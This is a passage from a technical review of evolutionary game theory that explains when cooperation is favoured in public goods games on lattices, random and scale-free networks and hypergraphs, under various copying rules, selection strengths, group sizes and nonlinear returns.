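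In a population of finite size Z, each return probability in the calculation is smaller by 1/Z. The pairwise comparison threshold is then n(Z − 1)/(Z − n), the same as in a well-mixed population of that size. For groups of five, it is 6 on a 5 × 5 lattice and 5.05 on a 20 × 20 lattice. The death-birth thresholds on these lattices are 4.6 and 3.62. Wang and Szolnoki's simulations on both lattices agree with the pairwise comparison formula. They started with half the players as cooperators and recorded whether the average final share of cooperators was above or below one half.

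### The same thresholds as Prisoner's Dilemmas

The benefit-to-cost ratio of the equivalent pairwise games, β/γ = r(n − 1)/(n − r), shows how demanding these conditions are. Under pairwise comparison, weak selection favours cooperators only if r exceeds n. The cost γ is then negative, so contributors get back more than they put in and there is no dilemma. Neighbours therefore do not help cooperators in a true Prisoner's Dilemma under this rule with weak selection.

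Putting r = n²/(n + 2) into the ratio gives the condition for death-birth without triangles:

β/γ > n(n − 1)/2

This expression follows by arithmetic from two published results, Li and colleagues' threshold and Hauert and Szabó's conversion. For groups of five, the ratio β/γ must exceed 10. With c = 1, the threshold is r = 3.57, which gives β = 0.71 and γ = 0.071.

A ratio of 10 is much higher than the 4 that Ohtsuki and colleagues' rule requires with the same four neighbours, because the payoffs differ. Their game is equivalent to a public goods game with the single-group payoff, in which β/γ > k becomes r > n/2, or a threshold of 2.5 for groups of five. Repeating the random-walk calculation with the single-group payoff gives the same value.

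Under the all-groups payoff, a contribution also benefits players two steps away, who are a cooperator's rivals under death-birth updating. In the calculation, a cooperator with the single-group payoff ends up two shares ahead of its rivals for its one contribution, where a share is r·c/n. With the all-groups payoff, it ends up seven shares ahead for five contributions, or 1.4 per contribution. Under pairwise comparison, it is one share ahead per contribution with either payoff. Dividing the group size by these leads per contribution gives the thresholds of 2.5, 3.57 and 5.

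| Copying rule, groups of five, weak selection | Distance of the rivals | r needed: single-group payoff | r needed: all-groups payoff | β/γ needed: single-group payoff | β/γ needed: all-groups payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | one step | 5 | 5 | no finite ratio | no finite ratio |
| Birth-death | one step | 5 | 5 | no finite ratio | no finite ratio |
| Imitation | one and two steps | 3 | 3.95 | 6 | 15 |
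| Death-birth | two steps | 2.5 | 3.57 | 4 | 10 |

These values are for a large population with four neighbours per player and no triangles. They reverse the usual ranking of the two payoffs in Flores and colleagues' simulations at K = 0.1, where cooperation was generally more common with the all-groups payoff. Players in those simulations used pairwise comparison under much stronger selection, so the results do not contradict each other. But simulations with a single copying rule are not enough to justify preferring one way of counting payoffs.

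### Reluctance to change strategy

Under imitation, players compete partly with neighbours and partly with players two steps away. Wang and Szolnoki connect this rule to the others through inertia, a bonus τ that a player adds to its own side when it chooses between its strategy and those of its neighbours. With no bonus the rule is ordinary imitation. A very negative τ removes the player's own strategy from the competition and leaves only its neighbours, which is death-birth. For groups of five in a large population, the threshold is

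r > (50 + 25e^τ)/(14 + 5e^τ)

| Inertia τ | very negative | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r needed | 3.57 | 3.64 | 3.95 | 4.61 | 4.93 | 5 |

Inertia thus makes cooperation harder, and at its highest level it removes all benefit from having neighbours. But inertia has no effect under pairwise comparison, where the threshold stays at n for every τ.

To explain the effect under imitation, Wang and Szolnoki compared lattices of 100 × 100 players at r = 4. After 100 steps with τ = −2, cooperators had formed sizeable clusters. With τ = 4, the pattern still looked almost random, and defectors could find cooperators to exploit nearly everywhere. Wang and Szolnoki conclude that inertia harms cooperators by slowing the growth of clusters.

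Slower clustering cannot be the whole reason, because inertia also makes players copy less often under pairwise comparison without moving the threshold. The random-walk calculation offers a more direct explanation: inertia shifts competition towards direct neighbours, who benefit more from a cooperator's contributions than distant players do. Direct neighbours account for a share 2e^τ/(k + 2e^τ) of a player's competition. For k = 4, this share rises from one third at τ = 0 to 79 per cent at τ = 2. It rises because a player with strong inertia rarely switches strategy, and its switches depend on how much more the copied neighbour earns than the player itself.

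The result applies only to weak selection. Wang and Szolnoki note that earlier studies with stronger selection found that a suitable amount of inertia can promote cooperation.

### Why stronger selection lets pairwise comparison help

Pairwise comparison does not help cooperators under weak selection, but with K = 0.5 and the all-groups payoff they survive on the square lattice from r = 3.74. The difference may come from two features of weak selection that the random-walk calculation relies on and that are absent at K = 0.5.

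One factor is the arrangement of the players. Under random copying in groups of five, a cooperator next to a defector receives, on average, five more shares than the defector. At r = 4 each share is worth 0.8, so the cooperator receives 4 more but contributes 5, and ends up 1 behind. Individual pairs vary widely. A cooperator on a straight border earns 3.8 more than the defector facing it, while a lone cooperator earns 2.6 less than its neighbours.

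When K is 50, the defector at the straight border copies the cooperator with probability 0.519 in each comparison, and the lone cooperator copies a defector with probability 0.513. Both are close to one half, so the payoff differences hardly matter and random copying still determines the pattern. When K is 0.5, both probabilities exceed 0.99. Lone cooperators disappear almost as soon as they compare payoffs, and straight borders move towards the defectors. The remaining cooperators are mostly in clusters, where they have a larger lead than random copying would give them.

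The other feature is that, when selection is weak, the chance of copying rises linearly with the payoff gap. Only the average gap then matters, so a very large deficit counts for much more than a moderate one. At K = 0.5, the chance of copying barely rises further once the gap exceeds two or three units. At r = 4, the worst-placed cooperator earns 9 less than its defecting neighbour but is scarcely more likely to switch than one who earns 2.6 less. A few very bad positions therefore no longer cancel the advantage of many moderately good ones.

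The simulations fit this account as far as they go, since the survival threshold rises to 5 as K increases. But stronger selection does not always help cooperators. On the square lattice, they also lose the benefit of their neighbours when K is close to zero, because their clusters need occasional copying mistakes to advance. This happens both in the pairwise games of Szolnoki and colleagues and in Flores and colleagues' simulations with the single-group payoff.

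### What weak selection leaves out

Much of the theory of cooperation assumes weak selection, as *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* notes. The usual justification is that a single game is only one of many influences on an individual's success. The assumption also makes exact answers possible, since payoffs become a small correction to random copying, but those answers need not hold when selection is stronger.

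An advantage under weak selection can be very small. Take the pairwise game with four neighbours, 100 players, β = 6 and γ = 1, which is equivalent to a public goods game with r = 3 and the single-group payoff. Death-birth favours cooperation here. In Chen's formula, the chance that a single cooperator takes over is about

0.01 + 0.8w

where w is the weight of the payoffs in a player's fitness. If w is 0.001, the chance rises from 1 per cent to about 1.08 per cent. If half the players cooperate at the start, the chance that all of them eventually cooperate rises from 50 to about 52 per cent. Chance still decides nearly every individual run.

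The weak-selection thresholds also measure something different from those in simulations with stronger selection. Under weak selection the population eventually becomes all cooperators or all defectors, and for the linear public goods game a single value of r separates the conditions that favour each outcome. At K = 0.5, cooperators and defectors coexist when r is between 3.74 and 5.49. The death-birth threshold of 3.57 is close to the survival threshold of 3.74, but the two are not comparable, because the first is where a cooperator's chance of taking over rises above 1/Z and the second is where cooperators can begin to persist alongside defectors.

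The theory also gives no threshold for how weak selection has to be. Chen's formula holds for each network once w is small enough, but the size of the error depends on the network. A value of w that is small enough for 100 players may be too large for a million, because slight payoff advantages have more time to accumulate in a large population before chance eliminates either strategy.

A general formula for selection strengths between weak and strong is unlikely. According to Allen and colleagues, working out the result of a game on an arbitrary network is NP-hard when selection is not weak, and nobody knows a method for NP-hard problems that stays fast as the problem grows. Particular networks, such as lattices, may still be manageable. For now, researchers estimate thresholds such as 3.74 by simulation, and they have to repeat the simulations for each copying rule and noise level.

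## Group size, triangles and unequal numbers of neighbours

Most of the thresholds so far come from groups of five on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. Hauert and Szabó concluded that cooperation gets harder as groups grow, while Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, concluded that very large groups can promote it. They disagree mostly about how to measure r.

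### Two ways to measure the same threshold

Hauert and Szabó used the same copying rule throughout and varied the neighbourhood. In the two-player games, each player had eight neighbours and played them one at a time.

| Players in a group | Neighbours per player | Survival threshold | Takeover threshold | Survival threshold divided by n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.735 | 1.94 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 0.48 |
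| 7 | 6 | 2.75 | 3.75 | 0.39 |
| 9 | 8 | 3.265 | 4.725 | 0.36 |

The r that cooperators need to survive rises with group size, but the corresponding r/n, the part of each dollar that returns to the contributor, falls. Whether larger groups help cooperators depends on whether r or r/n stays fixed as the group grows. If the pool always triples, cooperators survive in groups of five and seven but die out in groups of nine. If every dollar instead returns 45 cents to each member, however many there are, as with Schelling's lighthouse, larger groups help. Then r is 2.25 in a group of five, which is too low for cooperators to survive, and 4.05 in a group of nine, which is enough.

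The ratio r/n can also be used to compare the lattice with a large well-mixed population, where cooperators need r/n above 1. By this measure, neighbourhoods help cooperators more in larger groups, even though larger groups need a higher r.

Both group size and the number of neighbours vary from row to row. Hauert and Szabó also ran the two-player game on a lattice of hexagonal cells, where each player has six neighbours, and the survival threshold fell from 1.735 to 1.675. They explain that clusters of cooperators are more exposed to exploitation when players have more neighbours. This effect is separate from group size, because groups had two members in both cases.

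### Very large groups

Szolnoki and Perc simulated groups of 5 to 445 players on the square lattice. Each player belonged to as many groups as a group had members and added up its earnings from all of them. They raised the noise K in proportion to the group size, so that larger payoffs did not by themselves make copying less random.

In groups of five, cooperators need an r/n of about 0.75 to survive. In groups of 301, they still died out at 0.24 but came close to surviving, so a contributor needs to get back only about a quarter of each dollar. In a group that large, an r/n of 0.24 means that each dollar grows to about $72 in the pool.

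The payoffs at a border explain both halves of this result. Take square groups of n players, such as 3 × 3 or 17 × 17, and a straight border between cooperators and defectors. Counting shared groups as before, a cooperator at the border earns more than the defector facing it when

r > √n

A lone defector among cooperators, on the other hand, earns more than the players directly beside it until r exceeds n√n.

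| Group | Border favours cooperators above | The same, as r/n | Lone defector leads its nearest neighbours up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 27 |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 125 |
| 17 × 17 | 17 | 0.06 | 4,913 |

As groups grow, a solid front of cooperators can advance with a smaller return per dollar, but scattered defectors become almost impossible to beat. The range of r between these two thresholds widens greatly. Szolnoki and Perc also report that the range in which both strategies coexist expands with group size.

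In their simulations with groups of five at r/n = 0.7, the share of cooperators fell steadily to zero. With groups of 445 at r/n = 0.6, cooperators first spread rapidly and nearly eliminated the defectors. The few remaining defectors, surrounded by high-earning cooperators, then earned far more than anyone else and spread until no cooperators were left. In lattice games, it is usually the cooperators who recover from small numbers.

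Szolnoki and Perc also varied whom players could copy: their four nearest neighbours, anyone in the group centred on them, or anyone in any of their groups. At every group size, cooperators survived at the lowest r when players copied only their nearest neighbours, and needed the highest r when players copied from all their groups. Copying more distant players probably makes cooperation harder to sustain because it scatters cooperators among defectors instead of extending a cluster.

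When players earned only from their own group but copied from all the groups they belonged to, the required r/n fell only until groups reached an intermediate size. It then rose, though it stayed below the 0.915 required in groups of five. Szolnoki and Perc conclude that large groups help most when players earn from people they do not copy. Earlier work on pairwise games had found the opposite, that cooperation declined as there was less overlap between the people players played with and the people they copied. The two results may be compatible, since players in the large groups still played with all the neighbours they copied and also had other partners.

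### Triangles

Enlarging a group on a lattice also adds triangles of mutual neighbours. The square lattice has none with four neighbours, but with eight, 12 of the 28 possible pairs of a player's neighbours are themselves linked. Let t be this proportion, which network scientists call the clustering coefficient. For death-birth copying, weak selection and a large network where every site has the same surroundings, Wang and Su give the threshold

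r > n²/(n + 2 + (n − 2)t)

This is another form of the random-walk formula from the previous section. A walk that returns to its start in three steps has gone round a triangle, so the chance of such a return can be written in terms of t.

| Lattice | n | t | r needed, death-birth | The same, as r/n | r needed, pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb, three neighbours | 4 | 0 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 4 |
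| Square, four neighbours | 5 | 0 | 3.57 | 0.71 | 5 |
| Kagomé, four neighbours | 5 | 1/3 | 3.13 | 0.63 | 5 |
| Triangular, six neighbours | 7 | 2/5 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 7 |
| Square, eight neighbours | 9 | 3/7 | 5.79 | 0.64 | 9 |

The kagome lattice consists of triangles joined at their corners, so each player sits in two of them. It has the same group size as the four-neighbour square lattice, and the triangles alone cause its lower threshold.

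Triangles matter under death-birth updating because a cooperator's rival is two steps away and the rival's groups extend another two steps, so its earnings depend on players up to four steps from the cooperator. With triangles, players at the fourth step are less likely to cooperate than those at the third, so the rival earns less. Under pairwise comparison, the rival is one step away and its groups reach only the third step. Similarity up to that point depends on the chance of returning in two steps, which is 1/k with or without triangles. In pairwise games, the rival's partners are one step from it, so even under death-birth updating its earnings depend only on players up to the third step, and triangles make no difference.

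Without triangles, r/n under death-birth updating would rise with group size, from 0.71 for five players to 0.82 for nine. The added triangles lower the nine-player value to 0.64, and the formula gives almost the same value for groups of 25 and much larger square groups. The steep fall in r/n with group size that Szolnoki and Perc found does not appear under weak selection.

Wang and Su also tested the effect of triangles on irregular networks of 100 players. They started from a ring in which each player has two neighbours on either side, where t is one half, and redirected links at random, which destroys triangles. The death-birth threshold rose as they redirected more links. Their formula gives 3.06 for the original ring and 3.77 for a network of the same size and number of links without triangles. The effect was slight under pairwise comparison.

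Perc and colleagues seem to disagree in their 2013 review, where they argue that playing in groups makes the differences between lattices irrelevant. Their evidence concerns how noise affects survival under pairwise comparison, and under that rule the weak-selection result is also the same with and without triangles. The claim does not extend to death-birth updating.

In pairwise games with strong selection, the arrangement of neighbours strongly affects cooperation. In *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, Segovia-Martin (2026) ran Nowak and May's game, in which players copy the highest earner nearby, on a square lattice and on a random network with few short loops. Both had 10,000 players with eight neighbours each. On the lattice, about 43 per cent of players cooperated at T = 1.6, and cooperation collapsed near T = 5/3. On the random network, cooperation began to decline at about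 T = 1.1, and only 19 per cent of players cooperated at T = 1.45.

The few cooperators who survived at higher T formed solid rectangles of at least 3 × 3 on the lattice. The middle player of such a block earns 8 and the best-placed defector outside earns 3T, so the others in the block keep copying the middle player as long as T is below 8/3. On the random network, the survivors mostly formed stars, each a cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours. The outer players earn only 1 each, but they keep cooperating because they can see the centre earning 8. Defectors outside earn T from one cooperator and have no reason to copy an outer player, so the star neither grows nor shrinks.

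### Hubs and the cost of contributing

The number of neighbours varies more in real social networks than on lattices. In a scale-free network, most people have few links and a small number of hubs have very many. Santos, Santos and Pacheco introduced such networks to the public goods game in 2008, with each player again the centre of a group that contains all its neighbours. They tried two rules for how much a cooperator contributes when players belong to different numbers of groups. Under the first, a cooperator contributes c to every game, so a hub with 49 neighbours, which belongs to 50 groups, contributes 50c in total. Under the second, each cooperator splits a total of c equally among its groups, so the same hub puts c/50 into each.

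Splitting a fixed cost c across groups favours hubs who cooperate. A player with two neighbours puts a third of c into each of its three groups, so a hub surrounded by such players collects large shares from many groups while contributing only c in total. A hub who defects saves c, the same as any other player. According to the review *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020), scale-free networks greatly enhanced cooperation when cooperators split one cost across their games, and the effect was smaller when they bore a separate cost in each game.

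Hubs matter because others copy them. In *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026) describe how a defecting hub loses income when its neighbours copy it and stop contributing, while a cooperating hub earns more with every neighbour that copies it.

Values of r need careful interpretation on these networks because groups differ in size. In a typical scale-free model with an average of four links per player, the least connected players have two neighbours, so their own groups have three members. At r = 3, a player who contributes to such a group already gets the full contribution back, whereas in a hub's group nearly all of the return goes to others.

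Manfredi and colleagues repeated the per-game version with 1,000 players and runs of up to ten million generations. Cooperators appeared on scale-free networks from r = 3, as in 2008, but the advantage over a ring tended to disappear in these longer runs. At r = 3, runs on both networks ended sometimes with all defectors and sometimes with many cooperators. From r = 4, cooperators took over completely on the scale-free network, while a few isolated defectors always survived on the ring. At r = 3, cooperators did worst on a ring with 5 per cent of its links redirected at random, where defectors almost always won.

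The same study added conformity, so that each player weighed a neighbour's payoff against how common that neighbour's strategy was in the player's own neighbourhood. This helped cooperators on the ring, where an isolated defector earns the most but its strategy is rare among its neighbours. Even a little conformity removed the last defectors there at r = 4 and above. Conformity changed little on the ring with redirected links and harmed cooperation on the scale-free network. A hub that considers only payoffs rarely changes strategy, because it never copies a poorer neighbour and neighbours with few links seldom earn more than it does. But a conforming hub follows the majority around it, so it can abandon a strategy that its neighbours were about to copy. With strong conformity, about half of the runs ended in full cooperation from r = 3 upwards, almost regardless of r. This is close to what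 copying without regard to payoff would give, since half the players started as cooperators.

### When a hub's groups stay small

A person with a hundred acquaintances seldom has all of them in one project. Gómez-Gardeñes, Vilone and Sánchez (2011), in *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities*, object that the 2008 model mixes two kinds of inequality by giving hubs very large groups as well as many groups. They built networks of 5,000 players from groups of a fixed size of three, four or five. Each new player formed a group with partners chosen either at random or in proportion to how many groups they already belonged to. Random choice gives players similar numbers of groups, while the second method produces hubs whose groups are no larger than anyone else's.

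| Copying rule | Cooperators pay in every game | Cooperators split one cost |
|---|---|---|
| A random partner who earns more, with probability proportional to the lead | cooperation starts at r/n ≈ 0.5 on both networks, but rises faster without hubs | starts at 0.2 with hubs and 0.5 without; in groups of four and five, networks without hubs do better at high r |
| A partner chosen in proportion to payoff | no difference | starts somewhat earlier with hubs |
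| The best earner, if better than oneself | starts at about 0.5 on both, reaches full cooperation sooner without hubs | starts earliest with hubs, reaches full cooperation sooner without them |

When cooperators paid the full cost in every game, hubs never helped cooperation. The advantage of hubs in the 2008 model therefore depended partly on the range of group sizes. Splitting the cost across games still let cooperation start at a lower r/n with hubs, but cooperation at a low r/n can leave everyone worse off. In groups of three, r/n = 0.2 means r = 0.6, so the pool shrinks before the players share it, and they all end up with less if everyone contributes than if nobody does. Cooperation persists there because hubs who cooperate earn a lot and others copy them, whether or not it benefits the group.

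### A threshold for any network

Until recently, the exact theory for public goods games covered only networks on which everyone has the same number of neighbours. Wang and Su extended it to any network, for weak selection. They start from random copying and follow each player's strategy back in time: the player took it from a neighbour, who took it from another, and so on. Two such histories eventually meet at a common source. The expected time until they do, the coalescence time τ, measures how different two players' strategies tend to be. For two different players i and j,

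τ(i, j) = 1 + ½ · (average of τ between j and each neighbour of i) + ½ · (average of τ between i and each neighbour of j)

and τ is zero between a player and itself. This gives one linear equation for each pair, or 4,950 for a network of 100 players, which a computer solves easily. The solution determines how many more shares of others' contributions a cooperator receives than its rivals do, and dividing the average difference in cost by the average difference in shares gives the threshold r. Wang and Su average a player's earnings over its groups in their main results, so that a hub does not earn more merely by playing more games.

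Their most striking example is the star, in which a single hub is linked to m other players, the leaves, who have no other links. Under death-birth the threshold is exactly 4 for a star of any size. Under pairwise comparison it is

r > 4(3m − 1)(m + 1)/((3m + 1)(m − 1))

which is 4.85 for a star with seven leaves and approaches 4 as the star grows.

Under death-birth updating, the hub's strategy always replaces that of a leaf that dies. If the hub dies, the leaves compete to replace it, so only payoff differences among leaves matter. Each leaf belongs to two groups, a pair with the hub and the large group around the hub. All leaves receive the same share from the large group. In the pair, a cooperating leaf gets back half of its own multiplied contribution, r·c/2, while the hub's contribution benefits all leaves equally. A cooperating leaf contributes 2c in total, so it earns more than a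 defecting leaf when r·c/2 > 2c, or r > 4.

Linking the hubs of many large stars all to one another lowers the threshold to 2 under pairwise comparison and 4/3 under death-birth. Linking the leaves of a star in pairs, so that each pair forms a triangle with the hub, raises the threshold to 5.25 under pairwise comparison but lowers it to 3.38 under death-birth, even though the leaves' own groups are larger.

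On random networks of 100 players, the threshold rose with the average number of links. Making the number of links per player more unequal lowered the threshold slightly at first and then raised it. In simulations with about four links per player, a ring with about half of its links redirected at random favoured cooperation most, and the scale-free network favoured it least. The 2008 result therefore does not hold under weak selection with averaged earnings.

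### Do groups favour cooperation more than pairs?

Wang and Su argue that group games have a fundamental advantage over pairwise games in supporting cooperation. They calculated the threshold for cooperation on all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players. In the group game, 98.6 per cent of networks had a threshold of at most r = 30 under the pairwise comparison rule, and 99.1 per cent did under the death-birth rule. The only networks that never favoured cooperation were those in which every player is linked to every other. In the pairwise game, no network favoured cooperation under pairwise comparison, and just under half did under death-birth.

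The two sets of figures measure different things. The largest possible group in these networks has eight members, so above r = 8 a contributor in any group gets back more than it puts in. A threshold of 30 is far above the point where the dilemma ends. In the pairwise game the dilemma never ends, because a cooperator gets nothing back from its own act.

On a star with seven leaves, for example, a leaf that contributes pays 2c and gets back r·c/2 from its group with the hub and r·c/8 from the group of all eight players. It therefore gains by contributing once r exceeds 3.2, whatever the others do, and the hub gains once r exceeds about 2.2. Yet selection favours cooperation only when r exceeds 4 under death-birth updating and 4.85 under pairwise comparison. Selection requires a higher r than self-interest does here because part of a leaf's contribution goes to the other leaves it competes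 with.

Wang and Su recognise this. They call the returned share self-reciprocity and note that above r = n the game may no longer be a dilemma. They argue that self-reciprocity is not enough either. In a fully connected network, which is a single closed group, cooperation never spreads at any r. Players who only copy others can see the returns only when there are separate groups. This is a finding about imitation, but it does not show that groups solve a dilemma that pairs cannot.

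Where a dilemma remains, group games show no clear advantage over pairwise games. With earnings added up instead of averaged, the threshold on a large star falls to r = 3/2 under pairwise comparison, and no player there gains by contributing alone. But solving the same equations for the pairwise game with added earnings gives a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3, which is also the ratio in a two-player public goods game with r = 3/2. On the four-neighbour lattice with death-birth updating, the group game requires a higher ratio than the pairwise game, 10 against 4.

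Wang and Su also applied the theory to four real networks: alliances among 16 tribes in New Guinea, the preferred working partners of 29 Australian schoolchildren, feeding relations among 69 groups of species in the Florida Everglades, and physical contact among 17 barn swallows. Across three copying rules and both ways of counting earnings, the thresholds lay between 1.4 and 2.3 times the average number of links.

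The tribes have 7.25 links on average, so the thresholds for r run from about 13 to 17. The average group has 8.25 members, so a typical contributor must get back well over the cost of contributing. Groups of that size drawn at random from 16 players would need an r of about 16, so these alliances help cooperators little or not at all in this model. Wang and Su conclude that real networks do worse than regular ones with the same average number of links, and that networks alone cannot fully explain cooperation.

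### Groups that do not come from links

All the lattice models and Wang and Su's theory form each group from a player and the neighbours it is linked to. Wei, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions*, object that links do not define groups clearly. Three people who all know one another may work as a trio or as three separate pairs, with the same links in both cases. Groups built from neighbourhoods also contain people who have no link to each other but still affect each other's payoffs. Wang and Su regard this as realistic, since people meet the friends of their friends.

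A hypergraph avoids the ambiguity by listing the groups directly. Each group, called a hyperedge, can have any number of members, and a player may belong to several groups. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues also specify the groups first in their networks, then derive the links from them.

If returns are proportional to contributions, the pairwise translation gives a threshold for simple hypergraphs. Suppose that every player belongs to q groups of n members and that two groups never share more than one player. Each player then has q(n − 1) partners and in effect plays one Prisoner's Dilemma with each. Under death-birth and weak selection in a large population, cooperation needs a benefit-to-cost ratio above the number of partners, as in Ohtsuki and colleagues' rule. Substituting the values of β and γ gives

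r > n·q/(q + 1)

Belonging to fewer groups makes cooperation easier, because a cooperator meets the same few partners in each group. With groups of five, r must exceed 3.33 if everyone belongs to two groups and 4.17 if everyone belongs to five. Under pairwise comparison, r must still exceed the group size n.

On the kagomé lattice, the threshold for cooperation depends on how groups are defined, even when the players, links and copying rule stay the same. If the groups are the lattice's triangles, each player belongs to two groups of three, and death-birth updating favours cooperation above r = 2, or a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4. If each group is a player and its four neighbours, the threshold is r = 3.13, or a ratio of 6.7.

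Wei and colleagues used random hypergraphs with groups of equal size to study pools whose multiplication factor, r, changes. Each group is either rich, with a high r, or poor, with a low r. After a player has had a chance to change strategy, each of its groups becomes or stays rich with a probability equal to the group's share of cooperators raised to the power α. A contribution therefore affects the value of later contributions as well as the current pool. With four cooperators in a group of five, the probability is 0.8 when α = 1 and 0.41 when α = 4, so a single defector is more likely to leave the group poor when α is higher. In the simulations, the share of cooperators did not change in proportion to α, and changing α for rich groups had a different effect from changing it for poor ones.

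## Public goods whose value is not proportional to contributions

The thresholds so far, and the exact translation into Prisoner's Dilemmas, assume that every contribution adds the same amount to the pool, which is not true of many goods. Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas*, give the example of yeast cells that secrete an enzyme to digest food outside the cell. The first producer may save its group from starvation, but later producers add food that the cells can hardly use. In other reactions, output rises faster than the amount of enzyme, so later contributions are worth more than earlier ones.

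### Four games from one formula

The payoff that Hauert and colleagues propose needs only one extra number, s. The first cooperator in a group adds r·c to the pool, and each further cooperator adds s times what the previous one added. In a group with i cooperators, every member receives

(r·c/n)(1 + s + s² + … + s^(i−1))

and the cooperators pay c. Returns diminish if s is below 1 and grow if it is above 1, which is called synergy. At s = 1 this is the usual public goods game. Otherwise the gain from switching to cooperation depends on how many others cooperate. With j cooperating group-mates it is

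r·c·s^j/n − c

For groups of five and c = 1, the gains are:

| Cooperators among the other four players | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 3, s = 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| r = 8, s = 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.12 | −0.22 | −0.45 | −0.62 |
| r = 3, s = 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.35 | 1.03 | 2.04 |

With r = 8 and s = 0.7, a player gains by contributing only when at most one other player contributes. The game is then a group version of the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each would rather stay in the car while the other shovels, but would rather shovel alone than not get home. With r = 3 and s = 1.5, a player gains by contributing only when at least two others contribute, so the players face a coordination problem.

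In a large well-mixed population where a fraction x of players cooperate, the average gain from cooperating is

(r·c/n)(1 − x + s·x)^(n−1) − c

which is zero at

x* = [1 − (n/r)^(1/(n−1))]/(1 − s)

In the snowdrift example x* is 37 per cent. Cooperators earn more than defectors below that share and less above it, so the two coexist even without fixed neighbours. The dilemma remains, because everyone earns 2.0 on average in this mixture, while a population of cooperators would earn 3.4 each. In the coordination example x* is 27 per cent, and cooperators take over if they start above it and die out if they start below it.

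Which game the players face depends on the value of the first contribution, r, and of the last, r·s^(n−1):

| | r·s^(n−1) below n | r·s^(n−1) above n |
|---|---|---|
| r below n | defectors take over | coordination: the starting share decides |
| r above n | cooperators and defectors coexist | cooperators take over |

Changing the group size can change the kind of game. Suppose the first contribution returns 60 cents on the dollar to each member, and each further contribution returns s = 1.5 times as much as the one before. Contributing then never pays in a pair, but groups of three or more face a coordination problem. With a single factor s, there is at most one mixed state. Hauert and colleagues note that there could be as many as n − 1 if each additional cooperator could add any amount.

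Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, let the multiplication factor depend in any way on the number of cooperators. They find that when selection is weak and new strategies appear rarely, a well-mixed population of Z players favours cooperators if the factor in a group of n players who all cooperate exceeds n(Z − 1)/(Z − n), the same threshold as for proportional returns. The factor in partly cooperative groups does not affect this result.

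Let B(i) be what each member receives from a pool with i cooperators, and let c be the contribution. A player who switches to cooperation in a group with j other cooperators gains B(j + 1) − B(j) − c. Under weak selection in a large population, every j from 0 to n − 1 has the same weight, so most terms cancel in the sum and the average gain is B(n)/n − c. In the coordination example B(n) is 7.9, which is more than five contributions, so cooperators prevail more often than defectors. In the snowdrift example B(n) is 4.4, which is less than five contributions, so defectors prevail more often.

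### Synergy with few neighbours and with many

*Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping* (2014) observes that theorists usually studied population structure with additive payoffs, and synergy among unrelated individuals. Li and colleagues combined the two for death-birth copying, weak selection and the all-groups payoff. With proportional returns their threshold is the n²/(n + 2) given earlier. On a ring, where each player has two neighbours and groups have three members, it becomes

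r > 18/(3s² + 4s + 3)

which is 1.99 for s = 0.9, 1.80 for s = 1 and 1.63 for s = 1.1.

Counting the payoffs at a border gives the same formula. On a ring, cooperators and defectors form unbroken stretches, and only players at the ends of a stretch can change. When one of these players dies, the neighboring cooperator and defector compete for the site. Each competitor belongs to three groups, and the dead player's last choice still counts in both competitors' payoffs. If the dead player was a cooperator, the competing cooperator receives 3 + 3s + 2s² shares of r·c/3 and the competing defector 2 + s, a difference of 1 + 2s + 2s². If the dead player was a defector, the difference is 2 + 2s + s². The two cases are equally common, so the cooperator receives (3 + 4s + 3s²)/2 more shares on average. This exceeds the cost of three contributions when r is above the threshold.

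For more than two neighbours, the rule is an approximation, because Li and colleagues put the expected number of cooperators into the payoff formula instead of averaging the payoff over all possible numbers. It predicted their simulations well for s between 0.9 and 1.1, except on networks whose nodes had differing numbers of neighbours, averaging ten. The middle two columns below give their threshold for a lone cooperator to have a better than 1/Z chance of taking over a large population. The last column gives the corresponding threshold for a well-mixed population with groups of the same size.

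| Neighbours | Group size | Network, s = 1 | Network, s = 1.05 | Well mixed, s = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 11 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 21 | 19.2 | 13.4 | 14.7 |
| 40 | 41 | 39.1 | 18.2 | 18.9 |
| 60 | 61 | 59.1 | 17.1 | 17.5 |
| 100 | 101 | 99.0 | 9.4 | 9.4 |

With weak synergy, the threshold for cooperation is highest at an intermediate number of neighbours. Adding members to a small group mostly dilutes each contribution, but in a large group the synergy outweighs the dilution. At s = 1.05, for example, the last of 101 contributors adds about 130 times as much as the first. With stronger synergy, the threshold falls with every added neighbour. With diminishing returns, it rises with the number of neighbours, and faster than in the proportional game.

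Li and colleagues conclude that synergy promotes cooperation among strangers but not among neighbours, and that synergy and local interaction together can do worse than either alone. But their comparison changes the group size along with the number of neighbours. The threshold r for cooperation is 18.2 with 40 neighbours and weak synergy, 1.8 with two neighbours and no synergy, and close to zero in a very large synergistic group. In well-mixed populations, the threshold also rises and then falls with group size. At equal group size, having neighbours lowers the threshold or leaves it about the same, so group size accounts for most of the increase.

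With synergy or diminishing returns, the r that cooperation needs also depends on which strategy is already common. Under synergy, a population of cooperators can resist a lone defector at a lower r than a lone cooperator needs to spread among defectors, because contributions are worth more where many others contribute. Under diminishing returns, the lone cooperator needs the lower r. The two thresholds are equal on the ring, as they are with proportional returns.

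### The spatial snowdrift game

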